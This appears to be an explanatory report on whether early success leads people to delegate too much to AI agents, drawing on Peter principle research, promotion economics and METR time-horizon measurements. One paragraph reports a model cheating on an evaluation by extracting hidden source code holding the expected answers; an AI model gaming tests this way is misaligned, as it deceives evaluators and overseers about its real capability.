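# The Peter principle and AI agents: whether early success leads people to delegate too much

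## What is the Peter principle, and what would it mean to promote an AI agent?

The Peter principle is the claim that organizations promote people for success in their current job until those people hold a job they cannot do. Laurence J. Peter, a Canadian-born professor of education, and Raymond Hull, a freelance writer, set it out in their 1969 book *The Peter Principle*: "In a hierarchy, every employee tends to rise to his level of incompetence." They were writing about human careers, but the same pattern could arise with AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools such as email or a web browser to carry out multi-step tasks on someone's behalf. A user might give an agent a larger job each time it does well, until something fails. Whether that happens depends on how people respond to an agent's success, and on how far the principle's assumptions about employees also hold for software.

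### The book and its reception

One of Peter and Hull's cases is a schoolteacher, named as B. Lunt in the Goethe-Institut's *Error in the System*. He taught well, so he was promoted to assistant principal, where he also did well because he was good with parents and other teachers. He then became principal and had to maintain relations with the school board and the superintendent, which he did badly. The principal's job is different from the teacher's, with more politics, longer planning and colleagues who don't want to learn anything new, but the Goethe-Institut points out that it is not necessarily harder. A principal who does badly isn't promoted again but keeps the job. Peter and Hull concluded that, given enough time, people who cannot do their jobs will hold almost every post, and people still on their way up will do the useful work.

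The book was satire, which Peter wrote as a rest from his research on teacher training, according to his Los Angeles Times obituary, *Laurence Peter Dies; Theorized on Incompetents*. The obituary also reports that 13 publishers rejected the manuscript before the book sold more than 8 million copies. The podcast Talking About Organizations, in *Hierarchies & Promotion*, describes how Peter mocked academic fashion by founding a "new science" of hierarchiology and declared some chapters true, without empirical support, because he said so. His hundreds of vignettes are therefore illustrations, not data.

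Scholars took up the idea anyway. J. Kane published a mathematical analysis of it in 1970. Lazear (2004), in *The Peter Principle*, offered an economist's explanation that doesn't require any fault in the promotion process. People a firm selects for an unusually good result tend to do less well next time because part of the result was luck, which statisticians call regression to the mean. Alan Benson, Danielle Li and Kelly Shue later looked for the pattern in the records of sales workers at 214 American firms.

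### Four assumptions

Peter and Hull's conclusion is inevitable only if four conditions hold: people are promoted based on performance in their current job, the next job needs different abilities, the hierarchy has enough levels for everyone to reach one they cannot handle, and nobody moves back down.

*The Peter Principle Revisited* (Pluchino, Rapisarda and Garofalo, 2009) uses a computer simulation to show that the effect of promoting the best performers depends on whether their competence carries over to the new job. The model firm has 160 positions on six levels, and each employee has a competence score between 1 and 10. Whenever a post falls vacant, the firm promotes the most competent person from the level below. If people keep roughly their old competence after a promotion, the firm's overall efficiency settles 9% above its starting value. If each promoted person instead draws a new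 score at random, unrelated to the old one, efficiency settles 10% below its starting value, and people end their careers at the level where their competence is lowest. Efficiency falls in this case even though the firm dismisses anyone whose score drops below 4.

Real jobs lie somewhere between these extremes. The extent to which the next job needs different abilities from the current one is called role mismatch, and Rajguru, Churchill and Graham (2025), in *The Peter Principle Revisited*, gave it a numerical form. They simulated 100,000 workers in a five-level hierarchy. Each worker has four skills (technical, management, compliance and soft skills) scored from 0 to 1, and performance is the weighted sum

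P = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + w₃c₃ + w₄c₄,

where each c is a skill and each w is the share of the job that depends on it. Take an invented worker who scores 0.9 on technical skill, 0.3 on management, 0.3 on compliance and 0.5 on soft skills. The bottom job is 90% technical and 10% soft skills, so she performs at 0.86. In the hierarchy where demands shift sharply, technical skill counts for nothing by the third level, and her performance there is 0.34. In the hierarchy where demands shift gradually, technical skill still makes up 65% of the third-level job and she performs at 0.71. Nothing about the worker has changed. Across the whole simulation, Rajguru and colleagues found the Peter effect strongest when the firm promoted on merit and the jobs differed sharply. With more gradual shifts it was weaker, though still present.

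*The gospel according to Peter* (1969), a review in The Spectator, challenged the assumption about levels as soon as the book reached Britain. It pointed out that organizations are pyramids. In a firm with one president and 42 people below him, at most two or three will ever succeed to the top post, and the rest will stay where they are, however able they may be. The review also argued that competence varies with effort, which rises at the prospect of promotion and drops as retirement approaches. It added that most people have no great wish to command, and that some firms reserve their upper posts for the chairman's relatives or Princeton graduates, regardless of performance. The Goethe-Institut adds that people learn and reshape jobs to suit their abilities. Together, these objections seem to rule out the word "every" in Peter's sentence, but they do much less to undermine the weaker claim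 that firms which promote people into different work based on performance will put some of them in jobs they cannot do.

According to *The generalized "Peter Principle"*, a 1993 entry on the Principia Cybernetica Web, the rules of a bureaucracy make it very difficult for people to move back down, even when they would be happier in their old post. Rajguru and colleagues name stigma and disengagement as two of the harms of demotion. The Peter principle relies heavily on this difficulty, because without it a bad promotion would last only until somebody noticed.

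### Promotion along four dimensions

Peter defined a promotion as "an upward movement from a level of competence" (quoted in We Are The Practitioners, *Every employee tends to rise to his level of incompetence*). An AI agent has no rank, so promoting one here means giving it a harder or different task, wider access, or less checking than before. An escalation is a series of such promotions, each following success at the previous level.

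Suppose the owner of a small furniture business sets up an email assistant to draft replies to customers who want an appointment. She reads each draft before she sends it, and in the first month she finds no bad ones.

She first gives it harder and longer tasks. It now has to settle a delivery date between a customer, a haulier and the warehouse, which takes a dozen messages over several days. The work is the same kind as before, but an early mistake can now spoil everything after it.

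Next she gives it a new kind of task, answering complaints. A good record with dates and times is weak evidence that the assistant can judge when a customer deserves a refund. This is the step that most resembles B. Lunt's move to the principal's office.

The assistant needs wider access to pay refunds, so she connects it to the accounts system and the customer database. It may make mistakes at the same rate as before, but the worst one could now be a drained account instead of a missed appointment.

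Finally she grows tired of approving every message and turns on auto-approve, a setting that lets an agent act without asking the user to confirm each action. The customer now sees mistakes before she does. The assistant's track record, meaning the successes and failures she has noticed, also becomes a less reliable guide. She hears only about failures that someone complains about, so the record could well look better than it did when she was checking.

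A human promotion usually delivers all of this at once. The new principal gets different work, harder decisions, the keys to the building and less supervision on the same day. An agent's owner can in theory grant each of these separately, but in practice granting one tends to lead to granting another, as happened with the refunds and the accounts system.

*The LLM Peter Principle*, an undated post on the personal blog Perhaps worth considering, describes a similar sequence. The programmer who wrote it recalls using the coding tool Cursor in 2024, when the user picked the relevant files by hand and the model edited them. That worked well enough for him to wonder why he was still picking files. Cursor then released an "agent mode" in which the model searched the code and ran commands by itself, and he found that it made more bad decisions because it had more decisions to make. Once agents had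 improved, the tools began to encourage users to stop reading the code and to run swarms of agents. In his account, harder tasks, wider access and less checking arrived together, and the vendor decided much of the timing, though one programmer's recollection cannot show how common this pattern is.

### How an agent differs from an employee

An AI agent such as an email assistant does not seek promotion, so any push to delegate more to it has to come from the user, the employer or the vendor. Peter's employees, by contrast, climb partly because they want the pay and the status, and he advised anyone who would rather stay put to feign some harmless incompetence. In *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (Rogelberg, 2026), Matthew Kropp of the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) says that AI cannot be hired or fired, has no performance reviews and bears no responsibility.

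Many organizations nonetheless treat agents as staff. Rogelberg reports a BCG study in which nearly a third of managers in the United States, Canada and the European Union described AI as a teammate or employee, and more than 20% listed AI agents on their company's work charts. Kropp's team also gave more than 1,200 human resources and finance professionals the same document, containing several errors, and told them it came from either a human employee, an AI tool or a named AI "employee". Those who believed an AI employee had written it found fewer of the errors. The job title was enough to reduce checking, with no earlier success to justify it, so agents can evidently be promoted for reasons that the Peter principle leaves out.

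An agent also keeps its old job when it is promoted. A school that makes its best teacher a principal loses that teacher from the classroom, but the furniture seller's assistant can go on booking appointments while it answers complaints. The Spectator's objection about pyramids therefore has little force here. People can always give an agent another task without waiting for a vacancy, and no narrowing hierarchy keeps it below its limit.

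Moving an agent back is easy in itself. The owner disconnects the accounts system or turns confirmations on again, and doesn't have to deal with hurt feelings. But outside changes can make it harder. *The LLM Peter Principle* describes repeatedly going back to Cursor's older mode while agents were unreliable, and getting better results, until the vendor disabled that mode.

A good teacher who fails after being promoted to principal is still the same person, but the model behind an AI agent may change while the agent's job stays the same. A better model can make the agent capable of a job it was previously failing at, so nobody has to move it back to its old one. But users can also trust the new model because the old one did well, even though they have never seen the new one do the work.

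Two writers on an internet forum argued over how much these differences matter. One had predicted that a variation of the Peter principle would keep agents in use just beyond the tasks they can do reliably, so that they would often look incompetent even as they improved. The other replied that the principle works on people because a person can be in only one place at a time, promotion motivates people, and employers dislike demoting someone they think well of. He argued that none of this applies to a language model, because a model that does one job well can keep doing it indefinitely, and a firm can quietly withdraw a model that fails a trial in another job.

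The first writer then gave up most of the analogy with promotion but kept the prediction. He expected that once somebody makes money with agents in one domain, others will try similar agents in neighbouring domains that are probably somewhat harder. He also doubted that firms would withdraw agents so quietly, since a firm that had replaced its staff with AI would have to rehire them and admit the mistake. He thought an agent that did only half of a job might still be worth keeping.

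Neither writer offered data. Their disagreement is about how hard it is to withdraw an agent, which probably varies: it is easy for the furniture seller but very hard for a company that has closed its call centre. Agents also spread from domain to domain largely because firms imitate each other. The firm that tries the harder domain may not be the one that saw the success, so delegation could escalate across a market even if each user were careful about her own agent. The Principia Cybernetica entry, which extends the principle to evolution, makes a point similar to the prediction that agents will look incompetent while they improve. A more capable system solves the easy problems sooner and gets stuck on harder ones, so being stuck marks the limit of its competence and does not make it unfit.

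### Four claims to test

Applied to AI agents, the Peter principle breaks down into four claims. Each could be true while the ones after it are false.

1. Delegation grows after success. People who have seen an agent succeed go on to give it harder or different work, wider access or less checking. It is not enough to show that experienced users delegate more than beginners, because the models may have improved in the meantime or the vendor may have changed a default. The telling comparison is between similar users whose agents happened to do well and happened to do badly.

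2. People read success as evidence about harder work. The furniture seller expects good handling of complaints because the appointments went well. Some of this is reasonable, since easy and hard tasks often draw on the same abilities. The claim becomes worrying if her confidence about complaints rises by more than the appointments justify.

3. Growth continues past the point where it pays. Failures alone do not establish this, because an agent that often fails may still save more than its mistakes cost. Someone has to count the losses, including the time people spend on repairs, and show that a smaller promotion would have left the user better off.

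4. People do not reverse the growth after failure. The access stays open and auto-approve stays on after a bad result, much as B. Lunt stayed in the principal's office. The claim is false if users routinely take tasks back or start checking again once an agent has let them down.

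## Why does success at one level overstate success at the next?

A month without a bad draft is some evidence that the furniture seller's email assistant is good, but it probably makes the assistant look better than it will be in its next job. Some of the good result was luck, which won't carry over. Some may have come from abilities that the next job hardly uses. The next job may also be harder, so an agent with the same abilities would fail more often. These causes usually act together, but a longer record corrects for luck and does little about the other two.

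### Luck

Lazear's model has two periods and two jobs. Each worker has a lasting ability, A, and a transitory component, ε, that varies by period. This component averages zero and is unrelated to A or to its own value in the other period. It can represent a good month or a measurement error. The firm sees only A + ε and cannot tell how much of it will last.

One job is easy and the other difficult. A worker produces α + β(A + ε) in the easy job and γ + δ(A + ε) in the difficult one, where α is larger than γ and δ is larger than β. Weak workers therefore produce more in the easy job, while the difficult job rewards ability more steeply. The two lines cross at

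x = (α − γ) / (δ − β),

and a worker belongs in the difficult job only if her ability is above x. Lazear assumes that most people fall below it, so everyone starts in the easy job. After one period the firm promotes those whose observed result exceeds a promotion standard, which he calls A*.

A promotion standard selects for luck as well as ability, because at any level of ability, people who had a good month are more likely to pass than people who had a bad one. Those who pass have therefore had better luck than average. In the next period their luck returns to average, so their performance falls on average. Lazear gives an extreme case in which a firm promotes everyone who tosses three heads in a row. One person in eight passes, and when the winners toss three more times, seven out of eight do worse.

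Most work involves some ability, so suppose that a worker's result is the sum of ability and luck, which vary independently on bell curves with mean 0 and variance 1. Results then have a variance of 2, and a firm that promotes the top 16% has a cutoff of about 1.41. The promoted workers' results average about 2.16. Because ability and luck vary equally, half of that average is luck, and the group's average ability is about 1.08. The promoted workers are still well above the overall average of 0, but anyone who expected another 2.16 will think that something has gone wrong. The other 84% averaged about −0.41 and can expect about −0.20 next time, so they seem to improve after the firm turns them down.

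A firm that understands this raises its promotion standard. When ability and luck vary equally, the best estimate of a worker's ability is half her observed result, so a firm that wants an ability of at least x should require a result of 2x. In Lazear's numerical example (α = 1, β = 0.5, γ = 0, δ = 1), a worker with an ability of 2 is equally productive in both jobs. With equal variation in ability and luck, the exact formula gives a standard of 4, and he reports 4.01. If luck has a standard deviation of only 0.1, the formula gives 2.02, and he reports 2.08. With no luck, the standard is 2.

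In the same example, a firm that took results at face value would promote everyone with a result above 2, about 8% of its workers. Their true ability would average 1.32, so they would produce an average of 1.32 in the difficult job, compared with 1.66 if they had stayed in the easy one. A firm that adjusted the standard to 4 would promote only about one worker in 430. Their ability would average 2.21, so their average result would halve, from 4.42 before promotion to 2.21 after it. Promoting them would still be right, because they would have averaged only 2.10 in the easy job.

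About one worker in 44 has a true ability above 2, but under the high standard the firm leaves more than nine in ten of these workers in the easy job. Lazear shows that raising the standard makes sense when fewer than half of the workers suit the difficult job, which he thinks is the usual case because most hierarchies narrow towards the top. When more than half suit it, the firm should set the standard below x.

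Lazear concludes that performance necessarily falls after promotion under any promotion rule, so the fall is not evidence of a mistake. He also takes the rarity of demotions as a sign that firms mostly get promotions right. This second argument is weaker, because demotion does harm of its own and a firm may well keep a manager it regrets promoting. His model describes a firm that sets its promotion standard correctly. Finding out whether real firms do so requires records like those Benson, Li and Shue studied.

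He also considers whether people work hard while a promotion is possible and ease off once the decision is made. The performance of people who are passed over should later rise if luck was the cause and fall if effort was. An email assistant doesn't work harder to win a promotion, so only the luck explanation applies to it.

#### Where an agent's luck comes from

An agent can succeed at a task on one run and fail at it on the next. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer model,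 answered 62.5% of the questions in a financial analysis test correctly on all five attempts. It failed at least once on each of the other questions, but a user who tried one of those questions once might easily have seen it succeed.

The effect of this kind of luck shrinks quickly as results accumulate. If ability and luck vary equally, luck accounts for half of an outstanding single result but only an eleventh of an outstanding average over ten results. Lazear finds that firms should wait longer before promoting when luck matters more, though waiting keeps able people in the wrong job. In his example, waiting rather than deciding early raises total output over three periods only from 3.000 to 3.004. An agent can do a month's worth of tasks in a day, so waiting for more results takes much less time.

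Easy first tasks are harder to correct for. Suppose the furniture seller sets up her assistant in January, when customers mostly want a delivery date and accept the one they get. In December they change addresses, miss deliveries and write angry emails. Checking two hundred January emails instead of twenty gives her a better idea of how the assistant handles January, but doesn't help her much in predicting how it will handle December.

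More data also doesn't help with errors that nobody noticed. If the assistant gets 85% of its tasks right and the owner notices half of the failures, its apparent success rate is 92.5%. The chance of ten tasks in a row without a noticed failure is 46%, but the chance of ten real successes is only 20%. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports that work OpenAI's agents have apparently finished can contain mistakes that need substantial human correction.

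Even professional testers have trouble telling real success from cheating. METR (2026) caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same standard setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR warned that the measured result depended heavily on how many such attempts it detected and how it counted them. A user who checks only whether the output looks right would count that kind of shortcut as a success.

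### Different abilities

Lazear offers a second reading of his model that is closer to what Peter and Hull had in mind. In this reading, the first ε is a lasting talent for the easy job, the second ε is a lasting talent for the difficult one, and the two are unrelated. In his example, a fine professor does not necessarily make a good dean. The algebra hardly changes. The firm promotes people who have a talent for the old job, and on average they have no special talent for the new one.

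The two explanations differ a lot for someone deciding on a promotion, though. Luck averages out over a long record, but a talent for the old job shows up in every month's results. An employer who waits five years will know precisely how good her teacher is at teaching and still won't know how he would deal with a school board. Under the talent explanation, people who miss promotion also don't improve afterward, because bad luck wasn't holding their results down.

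How well promoted workers can be expected to do depends on the correlation between performance in the two jobs, which runs from 1, when the ranking of workers carries over perfectly, to 0, when performance in one job is no guide to the other. If performance in both jobs follows a bell curve, a worker's expected distance above average in the new job, in standard deviations, is their distance above average in the old job multiplied by the correlation. The top 16% of workers are on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean in the old job. If the correlation is 0.5, as in the example with equal variances, they will on average be about 0.76 standard deviations above the average candidate for the new job. At 0.2 the advantage shrinks to 0.3, and at 0 promoting them is no better than choosing at random.

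Pluchino and colleagues' simulated firm lost efficiency by promoting its best performers when competence did not carry over to the next level. Choosing whom to promote at random would have been better, because it would usually have kept the best people in the jobs they were good at. Performance at the two levels can also be negatively correlated. Lazear cites a model by João Ricardo Faria in which the workers who are best at one skill are necessarily worse at another, so the best performer is a poor candidate for a job that needs the other skill.

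Lazear uses this version to explain how posts fill with people who seem incompetent. At each level the firm promotes people with a talent for the current job, so those who remain have, on average, less talent for it than the group that first entered. Lazear's "incompetent" means worse than the average newcomer to that job, so such a person may still do the work tolerably well.

AI agents have very uneven abilities even within one workplace. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's coding agents, working on their own, completed 79% of its researchers' tasks that involved monitoring the training of a model, but only 35% of those that involved launching a training run and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. TechRadar also reports success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.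 A researcher whose agent had monitored training runs reliably might think it natural to let the agent launch them too, but the success rate would fall by more than half.

These figures compare average success across kinds of work. We would need a correlation to tell whether agents that are better than others at monitoring are also better at launching. Launching a run may simply be harder. Either way, for a researcher with one agent and one record, a 79% success rate at monitoring is a poor forecast of success at launching.

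The gap seems widest where nobody can check the result automatically. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, updated METR's measurements and included work that calls for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the researchers asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The furniture seller can check an appointment against the calendar, but she has no similar way to check a refund.

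She also can't judge by how demanding the work would be for a person. Anthropic, which makes Claude, estimated how much schooling someone would need to understand each request in a sample of conversations from November 2025. Claude succeeded at 70% of tasks that required less than a high school education and 66% of those that required a college degree. That four-point drop is small for such a large difference in schooling, and far smaller than the differences between kinds of research work at OpenAI.

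### Greater difficulty

An agent's success rate can also fall when the work stays the same in kind and luck plays no part in the record, simply because the tasks get longer. METR measures this with the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an agent completes at a stated rate. It times people on software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, has agents attempt the same tasks several times, and fits a curve to the results. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula, which can be written as

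p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

Two points determine the curve. For Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR added to its chart in May 2026, Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* (2026) cites Ethan Mollick for an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. METR put the 50% horizon at "at least 16 hours". Taking the 50% horizon as exactly 16 hours gives β ≈ 0.84. The table is this report's own illustration, based on hypothetical users who start the agent on a 30-minute task and double the length after each success. It assumes that success on one task is independent of success on the others.

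| Task length | Chance of success | Users with no failure so far |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 95% | 95% |
| 1 hour | 91% | 87% |
| 2 hours | 85% | 74% |
| 4 hours | 76% | 56% |
| 8 hours | 64% | 36% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 18% |

More than half of these users succeed at all four tasks up to the 4-hour one. Their chance of success on the next task, at 8 hours, is 64%, even though the agent is the same, the work is familiar, and nobody has been unusually lucky. Each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. This is hard to notice at first, when the failure rate rises from 5% to 9%, but the doubling from 4 to 8 hours raises it from 24% to 36%. About a fifth of all users see their first failure at 8 hours, more than at any other length in the table. Only 18% get through the 16-hour task without a failure.

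The exact percentages are not very reliable. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it used, and the last row depends on a figure right at that limit. The 80% figure is also uncertain. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts it at 4 hours, which would raise the share of users who pass the 4-hour task to 65% and the share who pass the 16-hour task to 22%. Newer models and METR's newer, longer tasks will move the whole curve to the right, so a user who keeps doubling the task length would reach the steep part later.

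METR's doubts about the formula suggest the real drop may be steeper. Agents occasionally fail at very easy tasks, which flattens the fitted curve. When METR changed the data for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, so that it succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 and the 80% horizon almost doubled to over 2 hours. With a steeper curve, a user would see fewer failures on moderately long tasks, then a sharper drop in success as tasks got longer.

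In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, but beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. He concludes that moving from a time horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Someone who lengthened an agent's tasks from 2 minutes to 30 and saw no loss of quality could reasonably think that length doesn't matter, but would see quality fall when the tasks became longer still.

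The assumption that task outcomes are independent is probably wrong too. GPT-5 always succeeded at some tasks of about two hours and always failed at others, so the outcome depends heavily on the particular task. A user's tasks also tend to resemble each other. If her work suits the agent, she will get further than the table suggests, and someone whose work does not suit it will fail earlier. An unbroken run of successes is therefore some evidence that the next task will go well, but four out of four does not establish a success rate of 100%.

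### Success by task length in real use

METR chooses the tasks in its tests, and it found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded half the time on tasks of about 2 hours. Anthropic compared this with the model's success on tasks that users chose. Success fell to 50% at about 3.5 hours for requests sent through Anthropic's API, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software, and at about 19 hours on Claude.ai, where people talk to the model directly.

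People on Claude.ai can break a long task into steps and correct Claude along the way, and they tend to bring tasks they expect it to complete. Anthropic gives both as reasons for the difference, so it does not mean that the model was nearly ten times as capable as METR thought. The measurement is also rougher, because Claude itself judged whether each conversation had succeeded and how long a person would have needed, and the lines run through averages for types of work instead of individual tasks.

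People have more reason to be selective about long tasks than short ones, which makes success appear to fall less with task length than it really does. Suppose an agent would complete 64% of all the 8-hour tasks in an office, succeeding at 90% of one half and 38% of the other. If the staff can tell the halves apart and delegate only the first, they will record 90% success. They may not bother to choose among 30-minute tasks, where they record 95%. Recorded success then falls by only 5 points between 30-minute and 8-hour tasks, when without selection it would have fallen by 31.

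The 90% rate is accurate, but the staff's judgement helped produce it. If the manager responds by giving the agent every 8-hour task, the rate drops to 64% on the first day. Correcting the agent during a task also raises its success rate. A user who steers Claude through a long task and then turns on auto-approve has removed some of what made the task succeed, so results under close checking overstate how well Claude does without it.

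OpenAI's figures for its own researchers are much lower, and they count only the tasks that agents complete on their own. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 agents succeeded at 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those taking four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. Naam calculates from the company's data that its agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes, even after he adjusts for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and faulty tools. For Google, he puts the figure at about 9 minutes. He argues that benchmark horizons badly overstate what agents can do in messy real work.

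If OpenAI's two rates apply to tasks of about 3 and 6 hours, a curve of the same form through those points implies that only about one user in ten would still have a perfect record after the 4-hour task, compared with 56% in the table. Users who kept doubling the task length would then usually see a failure early, while the tasks were still short. The long run of successes that makes a large promotion tempting is more likely where the work is tidy or where people have chosen their tasks carefully.

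Selection may affect OpenAI's figures too. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports the company's warning that part of the rise since March may reflect changes in which tasks researchers delegate. The direction of that effect is uncertain. The success rate would rise if researchers learned what agents are good at and chose tasks accordingly, but fall if they responded to success by delegating harder work. Researchers could therefore be delegating much harder work even if the rate stayed level.

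## Do firms promote people past their competence?

In Lazear's model, performance falls after a promotion even when the firm chooses correctly, so a worker who does less well in the new job may still have been the right choice. To show that firms choose badly, researchers have to compare the workers who were promoted with others who could have been. *Promotions and the Peter Principle* (Benson, Li and Shue, 2019) makes this comparison for sales workers at 131 American firms. They found that firms favour their best salespeople for promotion even though these workers tend to make worse managers.

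Their version of the Peter principle is narrower than Peter's. They define it as promoting workers who excel in their current roles over those who would make the best managers. A firm can do that without anyone reaching a final level of incompetence.

### Measuring sellers and managers

The records come from a company whose software calculates sales workers' pay. Its clients enter what each worker sold and whom they reported to. The data cover 38,843 sales workers between 2005 and 2011, of whom the firms promoted 1,553 to manager. The 2018 working paper by Benson and colleagues used 214 firms, and its estimates differ somewhat from those in the published article, which replace them. The older estimates still appear in summaries such as NBER's *The Peter Principle Isn't Just Real, It's Costly* (2018).

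Benson and colleagues measure a worker by the dollar value of the sales credited to her over the previous 12 months, compared with colleagues at the same firm in the same month. A worker at the 75th percentile sells about 11.5 times as much as one at the 25th, so a worker at the 50th percentile who doubled her sales would rise only to the 67th.

Sales managers do little selling themselves. They coach staff, set quotas, assign territories and deal with other departments, and on average each has about five subordinates. Judging managers by their team's sales would reward those who inherited good teams, so Benson and colleagues follow workers who change managers. Suppose a worker sells $100,000 a month under one manager and $110,000 under the next, while sales in the rest of the firm stay flat. They credit the second manager with the 10% difference. A manager's "value added" is the average of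 these changes across everyone who moved to or from that manager.

The measure of manager quality is noisy. If it were exact, a worker who moved from a median manager to one at the 25th percentile would sell half as much, and a worker who moved to one at the 75th would sell more than twice as much. Benson and colleagues accept that some of this spread is probably error. Random error makes their estimates less precise but would not by itself make good sellers look like bad managers.

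### Better sellers, worse managers

In a typical month, a sales worker had a 0.23% chance of promotion. Doubling her sales raised that chance by 0.074 percentage points, or 32%. Among people with the same sales, being the top seller on the team added 0.66 percentage points, nearly three times the base rate.

Better sellers tended to become worse managers. A manager who had sold twice as much as another before promotion reduced each subordinate's sales by 6.1% relative to the other manager. For a team of five, the loss adds up to almost a third of one worker's sales. This estimate is much less certain than the one for promotion, with a 95% confidence interval from a 12% loss to roughly no effect. Earlier sales also explain less than 2% of the variation in managers' measured value added, so many top sellers became good managers.

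These figures cover only people who became managers, which could distort the comparison. Suppose a firm scores candidates from 0 to 10 on sales and on leadership, and promotes anyone with a total of at least 12. A candidate with 9 for sales needs only 3 for leadership, while a candidate with 4 for sales needs 8. Among the new managers, the better sellers will tend to be worse leaders even if the two abilities are unrelated across the workforce.

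That firm does give sales too much weight. But the averages could also differ at a firm that cared only about leadership, if the weak sellers it promoted exceeded its standard by more than the strong sellers did. Comparing people who barely got promoted is more informative. If a firm applies one standard to everyone, the strong sellers in this group should be about as good at managing as the weak sellers. If the strong sellers are worse, the firm has lowered the standard for them. The economist Gary Becker proposed this kind of test for detecting discrimination.

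Benson and colleagues studied these marginal cases by using the fact that firms promote more people in some months than in others. A marginal case is a worker who becomes a manager in a month with many promotions but would have missed out in a month with few. Nobody can identify such workers individually, but a statistical method called instrumental variables can estimate how good they are on average. When calculating each month's promotion rate, they left out the worker and her teammates, so that one outstanding candidate could not raise the rate herself. They also removed from their measure of managers any change in sales that affected the whole firm that month.

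Among workers who narrowly won promotion, those from the bottom third by sales raised their subordinates' sales by about 85% compared with an average manager. Those from the middle third were about average, and those from the top third reduced their subordinates' sales by about 40%. Differences this large would be very unlikely by chance (p = 0.004), but their direction is more reliable than their size, which depends on how managers are weighted. The main analysis gives more weight to managers whose value added is known more precisely. When Benson and colleagues weighted all managers equally, the order stayed the same, but the bottom third's gain shrank to 15% and the top third's loss to 33%.

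Regression to the mean cannot explain a negative relationship between sales and later performance as a manager. If luck were the only problem, a top seller's advantage would shrink after promotion, but she would still be a better choice than a weak seller. A negative relationship means the firm could have had better managers by promoting different people.

Luck could also explain the pattern if a whole team had an unusually good year, its star was promoted to lead it, and the team then fell back to normal. But the pattern was slightly stronger among managers who took over a team they had never belonged to. For them, a doubling of the manager's own earlier sales was associated with a 7.3% loss in the team's performance.

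Benson and colleagues also checked whether strong sellers made up for this in other ways as managers, but found no sign that they brought in more direct sales, expanded their teams faster or kept better staff. Some top sellers may have turned promotion down, since the very best earned more than a typical manager. That should have weakened the pattern, because top sellers have the most reason to accept when they expect to be good at managing. The pattern also held outside the 2007–2009 recession.

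### What the firms could have used instead

Sharing credit for sales was a better sign that a worker would manage well. Large sales often involve several people, and the sales software recorded everyone who shared the credit. New managers whose typical order had involved twice as many people had subordinates who sold about 30% more. Yet at the same level of sales, workers who shared more credit were less likely to be promoted. Those who had worked entirely alone, known in the trade as lone wolves, were more likely to be promoted, and their subordinates sold about 29% less than those of other new managers.

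The evidence on collaboration is weaker than the evidence on sales. Both figures for later management narrowly miss statistical significance at the usual 5% level, and the advantage of collaborative workers is no longer statistically clear when only marginal promotions are compared. Sharing credit may also reflect experience with complicated products or demanding clients rather than skill at teamwork. A firm choosing a manager doesn't need to know which, as long as the prediction holds. But workers could easily add colleagues' names to orders if they knew that this led to promotion.

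Benson and colleagues estimated the cost of existing promotion policies by predicting, for each promotion, how well every member of the team would have managed. Subordinates would have sold about 12% more under the average passed-over teammate than under the person promoted. Choosing a teammate at random would therefore have produced slightly better managers, as in Pluchino and colleagues' simulated firm when competence does not carry over from one job to the next. Choosing the teammate predicted to manage best would have raised subordinates' sales by about 30%.

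The true gain could be larger than 30%, because a firm knows more about its staff than the software records and could look for candidates outside the team. It could also be smaller, because choosing the highest of several uncertain predictions tends to favour those that are too high, for the same reason that a promotion standard favours lucky workers. The estimate also assumes that everyone would keep working as before, but workers who had outsold a promoted teammate were 23 percentage points less likely to be with the firm a year later. Benson and colleagues therefore do not call the firms' choices mistakes, because a firm may knowingly accept worse managers to keep its sellers motivated.

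Predicting who will manage well is also harder in practice. *Promotion decisions and the adoption of explicit potential assessment* (2025), a field study in Management Science, found that after supervisors began to rate employees' potential explicitly, the people promoted did worse on average than those promoted before. According to the study, this happened because supervisors gave people ratings that were too similar, which led to inaccurate recommendations.

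Benson and colleagues also found that weak managers stayed in their posts about as long as strong ones, so the firms did not seem to correct bad promotions by removing the weak managers.

### Where firms rely less on sales

Firms gave sales less weight in promotion decisions when managers had larger teams, where a bad manager could do more damage. Doubling the average team size weakened the link between sales and promotion by almost 30%. Sales also counted for less at firms that paid sellers more through commission and bonuses, perhaps because those firms had less need to use promotion as a reward. The data behind this second result are less complete, with salary records missing for about a quarter of the observations.

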